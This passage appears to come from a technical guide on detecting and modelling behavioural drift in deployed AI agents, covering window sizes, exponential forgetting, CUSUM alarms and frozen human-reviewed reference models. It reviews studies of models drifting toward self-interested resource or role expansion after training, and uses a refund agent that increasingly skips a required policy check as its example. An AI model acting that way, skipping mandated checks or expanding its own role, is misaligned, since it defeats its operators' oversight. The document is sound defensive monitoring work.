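The most careful measuring method so far uses fixed questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked two small open models the same questions before and after deliberately changing the models through further training. One set of 30 questions, each worded six ways, tested whether a model would try to expand its own resources or role. Another AI model scored the answers.

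Kaplan first measured how much the results vary when nothing has changed, using a null test in which every model answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the difference between the two rounds averaged 0.6 percentage points over 40 cases and was typically about 3 points in a single case. The 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer.

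The minimum detectable drift, a separate measure of precision, is the smallest change the method would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors of the difference between two versions of a model. On the self-interest questions, it ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. When Kaplan found no drift, the method gave a bound on how much drift it could have missed.

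The shop can use the same calculation for the refund agent. If it replays 200 recorded prompts before and after a suspected change, the standard error of the difference in skip rates is about 4 percentage points, so the minimum detectable drift is about 11 points. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take roughly 1,000 prompts each time. Fewer are enough if the agent tends to make the same choice whenever it sees the same prompt, because comparing the two results for each prompt then removes some of the noise.

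Kaplan also found that testing under a single setting can miss drift. After training in which three quarters of the medical advice was harmful, one model's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest fell by only 1.2 points when it reasoned before answering, but by 30.4 points with reasoning switched off. The list stored with a Markov model should therefore include the reasoning setting. The tests used chat questions, and nobody has tested the method on records of tool calls.

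Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, similarly use repeat runs to decide whether replacing the language model has changed an agent. They gave three open models the same role description, memory and rules, and asked them to make decisions under pressure to break a policy. Reloading the same model changed the compliance rate by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Swapping models changed it by 3.3, 2.5 and 0.7 points for the three pairs, and they count the first two as drift.

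The evidence for those two is thin, even with 5,760 runs in the whole study. The 95% interval for the 2.5-point difference runs from 0.1 to 5.3, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. With a correction for three comparisons, the 2.5-point difference would not be significant and the 3.3-point difference would be borderline. Their second result is clearer. The stated intention was strong compliance for every model in every run, so asking an agent about its intentions cannot replace observing its choices.

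*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) presents the Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures into one number between 0 and 1. The measures cover the consistency of answers, tool use, cooperation between agents, and boundaries such as the rate of human intervention. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

All 847 workflows in Rath's study are simulations, so the reported fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% follows from the simulation's assumptions and is not evidence that real agents drift this way. The index would also miss important changes. The three measures of tool use have a combined weight of 0.25, so if all three fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.75, which would not trigger an alarm. An operator who wants to know whether the agent still checks the policy should measure the skip rate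 directly.

### How long a window to keep

Once the agent has changed, the model has to give less weight to old runs. Plain running counts adapt very slowly, and the published design of Koohestani's AgentGuard has no rule for discounting old counts. If a system without one had recorded 10,000 visits at a skip rate of 20%, another 1,000 visits at 40% would raise its estimate to only 21.8%.

The simplest remedy is a fixed window that keeps only the latest w visits to a state. A short window gives noisy estimates and a long one lags behind. For a skip rate q, chance gives the estimate a variance of q(1 − q)/w. If the true rate climbs by d per visit, the window's average lies about dw/2 below the present rate. The expected squared error is therefore

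q(1 − q)/w + d²w²/4,

which is smallest when

w = (2q(1 − q)/d²)^(1/3).

In the earlier example of an agent with growing memory, the skip rate climbed from zero to 40% over 200 runs, or about 0.0016 per visit. With q near 0.2, the best window is 50 visits:

| Window | Error from chance | Error from lag | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 visits | 12.6 points | 0.8 points | 12.7 points |
| 50 visits | 5.7 points | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
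| 250 visits | 2.5 points | 20.0 points | 20.2 points |

Even the best window is off by about 7 points, so a rapidly changing agent is hard to forecast from recent counts alone. If the rate climbed ten times more slowly, the best window would be about 230 visits and the combined error would be about 3 points.

A window length that suits one row of the transition matrix may not suit another. If a window contains 50 visits to state B and each visit has a 2% risk of a breach, there is a 36% chance that the window contains no breaches, and the estimated risk would then be zero. Estimating the rate of a rare failure therefore requires a long window, unless a test shows that the rate has changed.

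The same choice arises in process mining, which reconstructs business processes from event logs. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) sets the window's length with a method that biologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many activities have been seen only once, others probably remain unseen, so the window should grow. In the paper's example, two of five activities occur only once among nine events, and the estimated coverage is 82%, meaning that the activities seen so far account for an estimated 82% of the events the process produces. Coverage is a good guide to whether a window contains the possible steps, but not to whether it gives their probabilities accurately. A few dozen refund runs would contain nearly all the common transitions but still leave the skip rate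 uncertain by ten percentage points or more.

Exponential forgetting replaces the window's sharp edge with a gradual decline. At each visit to a state, the program multiplies all the counts in its row by a number λ slightly below 1 and then adds the new observation. The estimate is as noisy as that of a window of

(1 + λ)/(1 − λ)

visits. For a window of 50, λ is 0.961. If the skip rate climbs steadily, the two methods also have the same lag. After a sudden change they differ: forgetting gives the new behaviour half the weight after 17 visits, when the window gives it only a third, but 14% of the weight is still on old behaviour after 50 visits, when the window has discarded it completely. Forgetting also needs less storage, because the program keeps only the current counts.

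### Separate models and online robust learning

The best way to update the model depends on how the agent changes. Imenkamp and colleagues distinguish four kinds of drift: sudden, recurring, gradual (starting in some contexts and spreading to all) and incremental (many small changes). Windows and forgetting suit incremental drift. For a sudden change, splitting the log at the point of change and fitting a separate model to each segment works better, because the new model then uses all the new data and none of the old.

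The last visit at which the CUSUM total was zero is an estimate of when the change began, so the log can be cut there. Only the rows that changed need new estimates. If the refund agent skips more checks but the policy tool works as before, the shop can keep using all its old data on time-outs. The estimate of the new skip rate will be uncertain at first, with a margin of about 12 points after 66 visits. It will also tend to be too high, because an unusually large number of skips triggers the alarm.

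If the drift recurs, as when a yearly sale brings in different customers, the shop can keep the model it fitted to the sale period and use it again next year. Gradual drift may require two models at once. If a supplier moves its servers to a new version one by one, the operator can fit one model per server fingerprint and weight each model by its share of the runs.

An interval MDP can also be updated continuously. Suilen and colleagues give each interval a strength (the number of observations it counts for), which normally grows with every batch of data. To handle a changing environment, they cap the strength. Suppose the policy tool's time-out rate has an interval of 20% to 30%, and 25 of the next 50 checks time out. With a strength of 200, the interval moves to 26% to 34%. With a cap of 50, it moves to 35% to 40%. The cap gives each new batch more weight, so it works like exponential forgetting.

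Suilen and colleagues tested the cap on standard decision problems, not on AI agents. In one, a chain of 30 states, they swapped the transition probabilities partway through. Their method was the only one of those compared that found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. The price is that the intervals never settle on exact values. They can also exclude the true rate for some time, as both intervals in the time-out example do if the new rate is 50%. The worst-case risk calculated from them is then not a safe upper limit. (The algorithms for such calculations have a survey of their own, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.)

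Whichever method the operator chooses, they should test each updated model on the runs that follow the update. *AVOCADO* (2025), which proposes a competition for process mining on live data, points out that a changing process has no single correct model to compare with.

### A frozen reference

A model that updates itself is good for forecasting but unsuitable as the baseline for detecting change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that learned changing facts from one another. Control limits based on an early period kept raising alarms as the agents learned, while limits based on the latest 200 steps mostly did not. But limits that are continuously updated can adjust to a slow, deliberate shift in behaviour and fail to detect it.

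The remedy is to keep a frozen reference model, fitted to runs that people have reviewed, alongside the one that updates. If the refund agent's skip rate rises by one percentage point a month, each month looks much like the last. After a year the rate is 32%, which is clearly different from the reference model's 20%. The CUSUM test should take its old rate from the reference model for the same reason.

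A frozen reference will eventually raise alarms about changes the shop wants, such as better handling of a new product. Someone must then review recent runs and approve a new reference. If the program replaced the reference automatically after each alarm, it would accept harmful changes along with useful ones.

### A maintenance procedure

1. Store each fitted model with the versions and settings of everything that shaped its runs, and stop relying on its forecasts when any of them changes.
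2. Before a planned change, replay recorded prompts and make some complete runs on a test copy. Refit the rows that differ.
3. Run CUSUM tests on the few transitions that affect the failure risk most, with thresholds set on repeated runs of the unchanged agent.
4. After an alarm, compare like tasks with like and replay the fixed prompts, to find out whether the agent, its tools or its customers have changed.
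5. Start a new segment at the estimated point of change and refit the affected rows. Until enough new runs have accumulated, use the pessimistic end of each interval.
6. Compare the current model with the frozen reference every month, and replace the reference only after a person has reviewed recent runs.
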